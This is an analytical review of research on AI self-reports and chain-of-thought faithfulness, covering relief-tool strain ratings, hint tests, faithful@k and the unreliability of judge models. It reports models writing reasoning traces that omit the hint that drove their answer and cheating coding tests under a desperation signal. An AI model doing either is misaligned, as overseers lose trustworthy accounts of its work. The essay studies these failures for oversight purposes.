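Szeider told GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data until it passed validation. The task was impossible because the submission tool rejected every attempt with a new requirement, but the models did not know this. With every tool call, a model had to write a short label for its current state and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). A run in this study is a whole session, with about 50 calls on average.

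In half of the 80 main runs, the model also had a relief tool. According to its description, the tool resets the "internal processing state to baseline", and the model should use it when it notices "elevated processing strain or resistance". Each use returned a message that the reset was complete. In the other half, the model had a neutral status-check tool, which returned a message that all services were running normally. Neither tool affected the submissions. Each model completed ten runs with each tool at temperature 0. The runs still differed because Szeider randomized the error messages.

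Szeider compared the rating a model gave when it called the tool with its rating at the next call. After the relief tool, ratings fell by 1.17 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.39), although no run completed the task. The drop ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. GPT-5.1 had less room to fall because its average rating was 2.08 when it called the tool, compared with 4.00 to 4.66 for the others. Its ratings fell about a third of the way to the bottom of the scale, and the others' fell 39 to 48% of the way. Five calls later, Opus's rating was still 1.33 points below its starting level, while Grok's had regained about half its drop.

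The labels hardly changed. Positive ones such as "hopeful" rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and negative ones such as "stuck" fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, differences that chance could easily produce (p = 0.46). The comparison is coarse because about half the labels counted as neutral, but on this measure two reports from the same tool call gave different impressions of how much had changed.

### Description, response and an instruction to ignore the wording

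The relief wording appears in both the tool's description and its response. To separate their effects, Szeider ran two more versions of the experiment, one with a plainer description and one with a plainer response. The table shows the average change in rating.

| Model | Relief wording in both | In the description only | In the response only | Neutral tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
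| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | −1.14 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

Szeider concludes that the description is the main cause. That fits GPT-5.1 and Grok, whose ratings changed about as much after the relief response alone as after the neutral tool. For Gemini, either the description or the response was enough to produce the effect. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, though, because the plainer description still offers a "fresh start" and the plainer response still reports that the processing state "has been reset".

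The tool's description also can't explain the timing of the drop in ratings by itself, because the model could read it from the start of the session, before it gave the high rating. The ratings fell after the model called a tool that it had reason to expect would bring relief.

In another version, Szeider kept the full relief wording but instructed the models to "report based on task outcomes only" and to treat words such as "strain" and "baseline" as cosmetic. Ratings still fell by 1.12 points for Grok and 2.41 for Gemini. Gemini's figure weights every run equally, and the plain average over all uses is 1.71. GPT-5.1 used the tool too rarely for a reliable estimate. Opus never used it, and its average rating over the session was 3.53, close to the 3.65 in its runs with the neutral tool.

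### An error that averaging does not remove

Most of the variation in the earlier cases came from sampling, and a researcher can reduce it by averaging over more runs. Averaging doesn't work here because the error is systematic. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats a measurement. It defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably, which researchers generally assume averages out to zero.

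For a strain rating, this gives:

observed rating = rating without the wording effect + shift from the wording + run error

Suppose the wording lowers every rating by one point and the random error in each run has a standard deviation of one point. The root-mean-square error for an average of k runs is then √(1² + 1²/k), which is 1.41 points for one run, 1.05 for ten and 1.005 for a hundred. More runs reduce the random error but don't remove the one-point bias, so with a hundred runs the researcher would report a margin of about 0.2 points around a rating that is a full point too low.

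Self-descriptions can agree closely across runs and still depend on the prompt's wording, which repeated sampling with a single prompt would not reveal. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) compared the last words of models' self-descriptions under different introductions. When the introduction left open whether the model has inner experience, all 34 endings were experiential words such as "wondering". When it described the model as "just processing", 91% of 37 endings were mechanical words such as "process".

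Averaging over many wordings helps if some raise an agent's ratings and others lower them. But people who write tool descriptions usually want the tool to sound useful, so an agent with twenty tools could have twenty descriptions that all shift its ratings in the same direction.

### High ratings tend to fall anyway

The 1.17-point drop is harder to interpret because the models chose when to call the tools. If a model calls the relief tool when its rating happens to be unusually high, the next rating will probably be lower through regression to the mean, even if the tool's wording has no effect. *The mean side of the force* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) gives the example of a trial that admits only patients with a diastolic blood pressure of at least 95. Some of them were above their usual level on the day they were measured, so the group's average falls at the next reading even without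 treatment.

If ratings have a stable average and the correlation between one rating and the next is r, then:

expected next rating = average + r × (current rating − average)

If ratings average 3.5 and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.5, a first rating of 5 has an expected second rating of 4.25, a drop of 0.75. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), this effect is more noticeable when measurements contain more error and when researchers use the first measurement to choose which cases to follow up.

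Szeider answers that the models also chose when to call the neutral tool, and their ratings fell less after it. In a statistical model with an interaction term, the estimated extra drop after the relief tool was 0.87 points overall (0.47 to 1.27). The extra drop was clear for Opus and Gemini, borderline for Grok (p = 0.05) and not significant for GPT-5.1. This comparison rules out the possibility that any break from rejection messages lowers ratings by the same amount, though Opus and Gemini used the neutral tool only 10 and 11 times.

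Comparing the relief tool with the neutral tool doesn't rule out regression to the mean. The relief tool is described as being for "elevated" strain and the neutral tool as a check that the system works, so a model that follows the descriptions will call the relief tool when its ratings are high and the neutral tool when they are ordinary. Only the high ratings should then fall without any effect from the tool. The interaction model compares the drops without adjusting for the starting ratings, and the paper doesn't give the ratings at which models called the neutral tool.

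By the formula, regression alone would produce an extra drop of 0.87 only if the relief calls started 0.87 / (1 − r) points higher than the neutral calls. The paper doesn't report r. If r is 0.5, the difference would have to be 1.74 points, which is possible. If r is 0.8, it would have to be 4.35 points, which is impossible because no model's average rating at a relief call was more than 3.66 points above the bottom of the scale.

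A related problem is that the model writes its rating in the same output as the tool call. A model about to use a tool for elevated strain might raise its rating to match the tool's wording, then return to its usual level in later ratings. Ratings from the call before would help check this, but the published averages start with the tool call.

Other results suggest that regression to the mean doesn't explain the whole drop. Opus's ratings averaged 4.00 when it called the relief tool and 2.55 at the next call, which is below its average of 3.01 over all the relief-tool runs. Regression wouldn't bring ratings below that average, so at least 0.46 points of the drop need another explanation, unless Opus mostly used the tool early in the session, when ratings were lower.

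The best evidence comes from comparing whole sessions, because Szeider, not the model, chose the tool for each run. Between the first ten calls and those after the fortieth, GPT-5.1's rating rose by 0.47 points with the relief tool and 1.74 with the neutral one. It used both tools about equally often (13.0% and 12.6% of calls), so it faced about the same share of rejections with each. Grok's rating rose by 1.26 and 2.78 points, but Grok used the relief tool for 32% of its calls and the neutral one for only 10%, so it also had fewer rejections to react to with the relief tool. Gemini's ratings rose about as much with one tool as with the other. Each group had ten runs and the figures have no margins of error, so they support an effect of wording but don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

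The result from the version with the instruction to ignore the wording is weaker evidence than it looks. Szeider didn't repeat that version with a neutral tool, so Grok's and Gemini's ratings might have fallen partly through regression to the mean there too.

Szeider could check some of this with the existing data. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends adjusting each change for the starting value, or selecting cases by one baseline reading and measuring the change from another. A new experiment could avoid the problem if software triggered the tool at random moments and returned either neutral text or text worded as relief.

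### Whether the relief wording is information

Szeider is right that the relief tool is irrelevant to the task, but the model uses the scale to rate how strained it is, not how well the submissions are going. Parallel-forms reliability compares wordings with the same meaning, and the two descriptions of the tool differ in meaning because only one includes a claim that the tool will change the model's state.

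A model may have good reason to use that information. A worker who can't see into a tank should lower their estimate of the water level when a colleague says the tank has been drained, even if the colleague is lying. Likewise, a model with little access to its own state might sensibly lower its rating after a message that the state has been reset, even if the message is false. But that rating would be an inference anyone could make from the same text, so it would tell the reader nothing new about the model.

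The instruction to ignore the wording tests this defense, because the models were told that the wording did not indicate any change in their processing state. A model that was only drawing a reasonable inference from the wording should then have stopped. Grok and Gemini didn't stop, but they had been given two conflicting messages, and regression may account for part of their drops.

Rewordings that keep the meaning avoid this ambiguity. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested such rewordings of a welfare questionnaire in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. The models' answers changed with the phrasing, as Martorell and Bianchi (2026) note in *Don't Ask*. New information about the model's state cannot explain such a change.

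### A false report or a state that words can move

Szeider leaves two interpretations open. The report may be unfaithful, meaning that nothing relevant changed inside the model and it wrote a lower number because that suited a story about relief. Or the report may be faithful, and the wording changed an internal state, much as a sugar pill can ease a patient's pain. Ratings alone can't show which interpretation is right, but researchers have compared reports with internal activity in other models.

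A model's reports can fail to reflect its internal state. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added a pattern of activity associated with pain to open-weight models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity, could distinguish pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy. The pattern also affected behavior. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and 16 to 29% with a sadness pattern. These results make an unfaithful report plausible in Szeider's study but don't establish one, because Ferrara found reports that stayed the same while the state changed, and Szeider may have found reports that changed while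 the state stayed the same.

There is also evidence that ratings depend partly on internal states that wording can change. Martorell and Bianchi used probes for four states, such as wellbeing and interest, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Pushing a model's internal activity along a probe's direction changed its self-rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on a scale of 0 to 9. But the rating question also shifted the probe readings by about three standard deviations, as did an unrelated question about the length of the last response. Where ratings and probes were clearly related, the probe explained 13.6% of the variance in ratings when read after the question and only 2.0% when read before it. Ratings of one state were also often more closely related to another state's probe than to the probe for the state being rated. Wording can change internal readings in larger models too. *Fable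 and Mythos model welfare* describes a test in which Anthropic's probes showed more joy and less fear in Mythos 5 when the question began by introducing the company's welfare team.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found a signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they associate with desperation. In one impossible coding task, it rose as the model's attempts failed and dropped when the model found a way to cheat the tests. The developers of Szeider's four models could look for a similar change around the relief tool. If such a signal fell along with the rating after a randomly timed relief message, that would support the faithful interpretation, whereas a fall in the rating alone would make the report look unfaithful.

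Szeider points out that under either interpretation, the rating is a poor guide to whether an agent is making progress on the task, since it can fall while every submission fails. An operator would do better to count the rejections.

Whether relief wording weakens the desperation signal or changes only the rating matters more to someone who wants to predict what the agent will do next. Strengthening that signal raised the rate of cheating across seven coding tasks from about 5% to 70%, sometimes with no sign of desperation in the text. A lower rating could mean a lower risk of cheating if relief wording weakens a signal like that, but if it changes only the rating, an operator who adds a tool with such wording will lose a warning without reducing the risk.

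The same is true of Anthropic's welfare assessments, which include models' self-rated sentiment from automated interviews. The company describes Mythos 5.1's ratings as in line with those of other recent models, but the ratings could agree because every model answered similarly worded questions. If words can ease a model's state, kinder wording is an easy way to improve its welfare, assuming it has any, but it would only improve the score if the reports are unfaithful.

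## Hints that are mentioned in some runs and not in others

The strain study had no independent measurement to check the ratings against. In the hint test, researchers avoid this problem by planting one cause of the answer themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint.

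In April 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint about the answer in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Young ran each hinted question once per model, at temperature 0. Without repeated sampling, a 40% mention rate could mean that the model mentions the hint in 40% of its runs on every question, or that it mentions the hint in every run on 40% of the questions and never on the rest.

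### 128 samples per question

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeatedly sampled three small models (gemma-3-4b-it, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B) on questions from the reasoning datasets ARC-Easy, OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. They used three kinds of hint. The professor hint was a sentence like the one above. The metadata hint gave the answer in XML, a format for labelling data. In the black-square hint, black squares marked the right option in four worked examples and the hinted option in the real question. A judge model decided whether each trace made clear that the hint had influenced the answer.

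They first let the models pick the top-scoring token at every step. About 80% or more of the switched answers came with traces that didn't credit the hint, much as in earlier studies. They then drew 128 samples for each hinted question and calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

In this formula, n is the number of samples that switch to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples chosen at random from the n contain no mention. If four samples switch and one of them mentions the hint, three of the six possible pairs contain no mention, so faithful@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The researchers dropped questions with fewer than 16 switched samples.

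With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it came close to 0.9 at k = 16, averaged over the datasets. The two Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra samples changed little for any of the three models.

A revised version of the paper adds Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B on two of the datasets, with k up to 32. With the professor hint, Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 0.8 on both datasets, as gemma did on all three, and the other models gained less. The curves for the other two hints were mostly flat, but Qwen-3-32B was one of the few exceptions, with curves that rose consistently for both hints. Other reasoning models may therefore not show flat curves, though one model is weak evidence either way.

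### The same average, different curves

If a model mentions a question's hint with probability p in each run, the chance of at least one mention in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) averages this expression over a set of questions with different values of p. The table shows this average for three invented sets. In each set, the model mentions the hint in 10% of all runs.

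| Chance of a mention in each run | 1 run | 2 runs | 16 runs | Single-run reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every question | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 20% on half the questions, 0% on the rest | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 100% on a tenth of the questions, 0% on the rest | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

A study with one run per question would report 10% for all three sets. The last column is the share of variance that comes from differences between questions, as in the intraclass correlation. In the top row, a mention depends entirely on the run, so one trace is no help in identifying which questions tend to produce mentions. One trace per question is enough to identify them in the bottom row, where a mention depends entirely on the question.

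The first two points of the curve are enough to calculate this reliability. If f₁ and f₂ are the values for one and two runs, the variance between questions is 2f₁ − f₂ − f₁², and the total variance is f₁(1 − f₁). Dividing the first by the second gives 0.01 / 0.09, or 0.11, for the middle row. So at a given average rate, a single trace is less reliable when the curve rises more steeply from one run to two.

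Gemma's results with the professor hint look most like the top row. In the runs without random sampling, it credited the hint in 17 to 20% of switched answers, depending on the dataset. If every question had that same chance in each sampled run, faithful@16 would be 0.95 to 0.97, a little above the reported value of about 0.9. If Gemma always mentioned the hint on some questions and never on the others, the curve would have stayed near 0.2. This comparison is rough because sampled runs may mention the hint at a different rate. Still, it suggests that whether Gemma credits the professor on a given question varies largely by chance from run to run.

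The lower Llama curves don't necessarily mean those models omit the hint more consistently on particular questions. Llama-3.2-3B credited the professor in only about 2.4% of switched answers. Even if that chance were the same on every question, its curve would reach only 0.33 after 16 runs.

A rising curve may also never reach 1. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), which studies repeated attempts at solving problems, proves that the late part of such a curve depends on how many problems have a near-zero probability of being solved in a single attempt. For hint mentions, if the per-run probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, about 6% of questions still have no mention after 16 runs. If every question has a probability of 0.5, the same average, almost all of them have at least one mention by then.

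### Errors that one lucky sample can hide

Faithful@k is very sensitive to false positives, because one wrongly flagged trace out of 16 is enough to count as a success. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge model against 100 hand-labelled traces and reported a precision of 36%, a recall of 31% and an accuracy of 80%. These figures imply that the judge flagged 14 traces, of which only 5 credited the hint, and missed another 11 that did.

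The judge therefore wrongly flagged about 11% of the traces that didn't credit the hint. If it made these errors independently in each run, a model that never credited the hint would score about 0.84 at k = 16. The errors can't be that common for every hint, or the curves for the metadata and black-square hints would have risen too. But they might be concentrated in traces that bring up the professor without relying on the professor's opinion. What should count as a mention is also disputed.

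The researchers consider false positives less important because their other analyses use the traces that the judge did not flag. But faithful@k counts the flagged traces, so false positives can raise it. A judge based on GPT-4o produced only one false positive on the same 100 traces, so rescoring the samples with it would be a useful check. Missed mentions bias the faithful@k curve downward, and it isn't clear which error matters more.

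The flat curves are convincing for gemma with the metadata hint, but less so with black squares. On ARC-Easy, gemma switched to the metadata-hinted answer on 2,282 of 2,376 questions, so the hint clearly had a strong effect, yet the judge found it credited in only 10 traces. With black squares, gemma switched on just 69 of the same questions, and some of those switches may be chance changes like those in the clinical removal test. In those cases the hint did not influence the answer, but the test still counts its absence from the trace as an omission. The score from Anthropic's research corrects for chance switches, as Luo and colleagues explain, but the faithful@k formula does not.

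With the professor hint, the judge classed 643 of Llama-3-8B's traces as not crediting the hint, but only 118 of them were usable for a follow-up test, largely because many of the others were empty or contained only repeated end-of-text markers. An empty trace leaves out the hint because it gives no reasons at all. These counts come from the runs without random sampling, so they don't show how many of the 128 samples were empty.

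### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A language model does a huge number of calculations in parallel, and a trace has to compress them into a short linear text, so it will leave out some real influences. They predict that faithful@k should rise with k if a hint is missing because of this compression, and stay flat if the trace is unfaithful. On this reading, much of the unfaithfulness reported in earlier studies is incompleteness.

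Part of the disagreement is over what "unfaithful" means. Luo and colleagues call an explanation unfaithful if it omits a factor that influenced the answer (incompleteness) or cites one that didn't (unsoundness). By their definition, a trace that leaves out a decisive hint is unfaithful even if the omission is only a result of compression. Whether or not such omissions are called unfaithful, someone who wants to know whether gender affected a hiring decision can't rely on a trace that may leave it out.

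The prediction about the curve is the weaker part of the argument, because the curve rises whenever the probability of a mention is strictly between 0 and 1 on some questions, whatever the reason for the omissions. A model that learned in training to hide hints, but still mentions them in one run out of ten, would have a faithful@16 of 0.81. So would a model that leaves out the hint nine times in ten because it has limited room. The curve shows whether omissions vary from run to run, but either kind could be innocent or misleading.

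The experiment also doesn't test whether models leave out the hint because they lack space. The paper's summary attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but drawing 16 samples doesn't give any one of them more space. Zaman and Srivastava considered but rejected asking for longer traces, because models may stop early anyway and forcing them to continue might produce unnatural text. Anthropic's results are evidence against a simple shortage of space, since traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it.

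Other evidence suggests that some unfaithfulness comes from the question and persists across runs. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks, without using hints, for pairs of differently phrased questions on which a model's accuracy differs in a consistent direction, a sign of a bias behind its answers. For eight models, the researchers raised the number of responses per question from 20 to 100, and on average 77% of the pairs they had classed as unfaithful still met the criteria. Some decline was expected from regression to the mean, because they had selected the pairs for their large differences. The test measures bias in the answers, so it can't show how often a trace would mention that bias.

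### Silent traces that change the answer

Zaman and Srivastava also respond to the suspicion that a silent trace is just a cover story for an answer the model has already settled on. They selected hinted traces with no hint-related words and used causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into two parts:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hinted question, original trace) − P(hinted answer | original question, original trace)

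indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original question, hinted trace) − P(hinted answer | original question, original trace)

The indirect effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the trace the model wrote with the hint replaces the original trace in a prompt without the hint. Suppose this probability is 0.10 with the original question and trace. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.25, the direct effect is 0.15. If swapping in only the hinted trace raises it to 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.50.

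With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two datasets and smaller for gemma on two. So these traces helped produce the answers, even though they never mentioned the professor.

One of the printed examples, from the metadata test, shows how this can happen. The question is what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without the hint, the model reasons in its trace that the path must be complete, and correctly answers "closed". With a hint toward "open", it reasons that electricity needs an unobstructed path, so the path must be open. A reader can follow this argument, which may well have led the model to its answer, but can't learn from it that the model argued this way because of a tag in the prompt.

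The mediation result is therefore good evidence that traces affect the model's answers, but it doesn't show that they disclose the hint. A hint can influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it, and an overseer who finds the trace's argument plausible may be worse off than one with no trace.

The size of the indirect effect is also uncertain. The printed traces end by stating the answer, and if the transplanted ones did too, the model may have just copied the answer. Pal and colleagues removed explicit answers before sharing traces between models, and the same step would help here.

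The effect doesn't hold for every hint and model either. With metadata hints, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect one, which fits a model that takes the answer from the hint and then justifies it. For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of these hints was negative, so moving the hinted trace to the original question made the hinted answer less likely. In another test, the researchers replaced each silent trace with three dots. For Llama-3.3-70B and the metadata hint, this changed the answer in 1 of 471 cases on OpenbookQA and none of 188 on StrategyQA, so the model didn't need the reasoning in its trace to give the other answers.

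### An overseer with one trace

An overseer normally sees one trace per decision, so a faithful@16 of 0.81 is little help when nine in ten traces don't mention the hint. If another run mentions it, the trace the overseer sees still leaves it out. The mention also doesn't prove that the hint determined the answer in this run, because different runs can reach the same answer in different ways.

However, the other runs are useful to someone investigating a past decision. Suppose an auditor repeats the kettle refund request 16 times, and 15 explanations cite the damage while one cites the customer's postcode. The auditor can then test whether the postcode affects the decision by changing it in the file and seeing whether refunds become more or less common over many runs. Researchers running the hint test know in advance what to look for, but an auditor usually doesn't, so a single mention may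 be the only lead.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention of the hint, an auditor needs 29 runs if each run has a 10% chance of mentioning it, and 149 if the chance is 2%. A 2% chance is realistic for some behavior. Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers in line with hints, and in most of these settings less than 2% of the traces contained an acknowledgment of this. If the chance is zero, no number of runs will produce a mention, and it may be close to zero for gemma with metadata hints.

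Attempts to make explanations more complete can also fail when a model credits different factors from run to run. Luo and colleagues tested their method of deleting uncited concepts on questions designed to elicit social bias. They calculated that two runs would disagree about whether to credit a concept 6.2% of the time on average for a Gemma model, 7.7% for Qwen3.5-27B and 11.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. The method reduced the number of hidden influences from 19 to 10 in the Gemma model and from 12 to 6 in Qwen3.5-27B. In Qwen3.5-9B, the number rose from 15 to 16, because each run deleted a different set of concepts and new hidden influences replaced the ones the method had removed.

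## Judges who disagree about the same reasoning traces

Every result of the hint test depends on a judge's decision about whether a trace acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three judges to the traces from *Lie to Me*. Because all three judged the same traces, any difference between their results comes from the judging.

The 10,276 traces come from 12 open-weight models, and in each case the model had switched to the hinted answer. The simplest judge is a pattern matcher that searches for 38 kinds of phrase, such as "the professor suggested". The second judge, which Young calls the pipeline, accepts every match and sends the remaining traces to a panel of three language models, which decides by majority vote. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, which read all the traces and judged, yes or no, whether the hint had served as a reason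 for the answer. The pattern matcher counted 74.4% of the traces as acknowledging the hint, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%.

The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet was much larger for some hints than for others.

| Hint | Pipeline accepts | Sonnet accepts | Same verdict | Kappa | Accepted only by pipeline | Accepted only by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 | 883 | 2 |
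| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 | 267 | 52 |
| An answer key in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 | 151 | 297 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 | 313 | 230 |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 | 432 | 141 |

Judges can report similar overall rates while disagreeing about individual traces. For the grader hint, the two rates are only 2.9 points apart, but the judges gave different verdicts on 543 traces, or 19%. The rates are close because most of these disagreements cancel out.

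### Agreement beyond chance

The formula for Cohen's kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the professor hint, the judges gave the same verdict on 56.5% of 2,034 traces. One judge accepted 97.3% of the traces and the other accepted 53.9%. If they had decided independently at those rates, both would have accepted 52.44% of the traces and both would have rejected 1.24%. Chance agreement is therefore 53.7%, and kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

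Raw agreement between judges is misleading when nearly every trace gets the same label. Two judges who each accept 97% of traces at random will agree on about 94% of them. Zaman and Srivastava's judge was 80% accurate, but a judge that never flagged anything would have been 84% accurate. Their judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.2.

But kappa is also hard to interpret when the labels are this lopsided. Suppose two judges agree on 96 of 100 traces, and each accepts two that the other rejects. If they both accept 95 of those 96 and both reject the other one, kappa is 0.31. If they both accept all 96, kappa is −0.02. One trace makes this much difference because the agreement expected by chance is already close to 100%.

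Kappa can't reach 1 if one judge accepts more traces than the other. The pipeline rejected 56 of the professor traces and Sonnet rejected 937, so they had to disagree on at least 881, and kappa could not exceed 0.064. It was 0.06, close to the limit, because Sonnet also rejected 54 of the pipeline's 56. The judges therefore differed on the professor hint almost entirely in how strict they were. For the hint about an earlier answer, kappa was higher, at 0.11, but it could have reached 0.40, so the judges also disagreed about which traces to accept.

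### Mention and dependence

Young attributes the 883 one-sided disagreements to what each judge counts as an acknowledgment. The pattern matcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint, while Sonnet checks whether the answer depended on it. In a typical case, the model notes in its trace that the professor suggested B, analyzes the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The pattern matcher accepts the trace because it mentions the professor. Sonnet rejects it because the trace presents the answer as the result of the model's own analysis.

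The panel of models probably caused little of this gap. Young's *Lie to Me* reports that the panel and Sonnet received the same prompt about dependence. The pattern matcher alone accepted 96.8% of the professor traces, so the panel received only about 65 of them. If the panel had judged them all, its verdicts might have matched Sonnet's much more often.

Two of Young's tables conflict, so it is unclear how much the panel contributed overall. The pattern matcher's rates for the 12 models average 74.4%, which matches the published figure, but its rates for the five hints average 81.9%. The panel added more than 800 accepted traces according to the first table and about 70 according to the second.

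Young considers both readings defensible. Whether the trace shows dependence on the professor's answer matters more to someone who wants to know if the trace is an honest account. The model had switched to that answer, so a trace that describes independent analysis is probably misleading, although a few switches may have happened by chance. For an auditor looking for leads, a mention of the professor's answer can be enough.

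Sonnet was sometimes the more lenient judge. It accepted 297 metadata traces that the pipeline rejected, and rejected 151 that the pipeline accepted. In Young's example, the model chooses D as most consistent with the "expected format". The phrase matches none of the pipeline's patterns, but Sonnet generously reads it as a reference to the answer key.

Young had no human labels to show which judge was closer to a careful reader. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with people on the related task of deciding whether a model's security analysis of code was correct, partly correct or incorrect. Two human reviewers agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.56. A jury of three OpenAI models had a kappa of only about 0.15 with either reviewer, although it had the reference answer. The jury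 was too lenient, but when the researchers made its instructions stricter, it accepted almost no analysis as correct.

### Rankings of models

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first among the 12 models under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth under the pipeline (71.9%) and third under Sonnet (81.0%). A company choosing between the two for more open reasoning would favor Qwen by 27 points if it used the pipeline and OLMo by 13 points if it used Sonnet.

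The two judges disagree about which model acknowledges hints more often in 15 of the 66 pairs of models. Their rankings are stable only near the top and bottom, although *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable overall. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is in the top two under both judges, and Seed-1.6-Flash is last under both.

Qwen's fall seems to come largely from the professor hint. Sonnet accepted 24.2% of Qwen's traces with that hint and 96.4% with the grader hint. The study includes only traces where the model switched its answer, so a model's overall rate also depends on which hints it tends to follow.

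Comparing results between studies is even riskier. In Anthropic's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 39% of cases. In Young's, the figure was 74.8% when Sonnet judged the traces and 94.8% when the pipeline did. The choice of judge accounts for the 20-point difference between Young's two figures. The remaining difference from Anthropic's figure could come from Young's more explicit hints, a different version of the model or different instructions to the judge.

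### The same judge asked 50 times

Young's traces are single runs, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a study can't calculate its own noise from single runs. Young also reports only one verdict per trace from Sonnet, so we can't tell how often Sonnet's verdict would have changed if it had judged the same trace again.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often model judges change their verdicts by asking them the same question 50 times. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini chose the better of two responses to each of 29 tasks, at the default temperature of 1. They judged answers, not reasoning traces. The flip rate, the share of trials that departed from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. The medians were lower, at 4% and 6%, because a minority of questions produced most of the flips. For each judge, 28% of the questions had a flip rate above 20%. The highest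 rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses across the 50 requests. A judge that always preferred whichever response came first would therefore appear to flip about half the time, even with no randomness in its decisions. At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the way the provider runs the models, but order effects may have contributed.

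The judges also scored each response separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. A single score typically varied by about 0.6 points, and its ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The ICCs are low partly because Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated this effect for a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% per verdict. A related reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed.

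Repeating the question and taking the majority verdict raised agreement with the 50-trial verdict from 86.6% with one trial to about 90% with three, 95% with 11 and 97% with 20. After about 20, further trials added little. But on the 15 questions with the highest flip rates, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. This is because majority voting stabilizes verdicts more slowly when a judge is close to evenly split. If a judge accepts a trace 90% of the time, a majority of three votes accepts it 97% of the time. If the judge accepts it 55% of the time, a majority of 11 votes accepts it only 63% of the time.

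These figures measure how well a few votes predict the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared repeated votes with the correct answers on a deliberately difficult benchmark. Going from one vote to five raised a small Qwen judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the judge tended to repeat its errors. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that the most repeatable of 16 judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, was also the most biased by the order of the answers.

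In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 had test-retest reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.94 at temperature 0, so random variation is unlikely to explain much of its 43-point gap from the pipeline on the professor hint. Random flips would also have produced disagreements in both directions, but 883 of the 885 disagreements went the same way.

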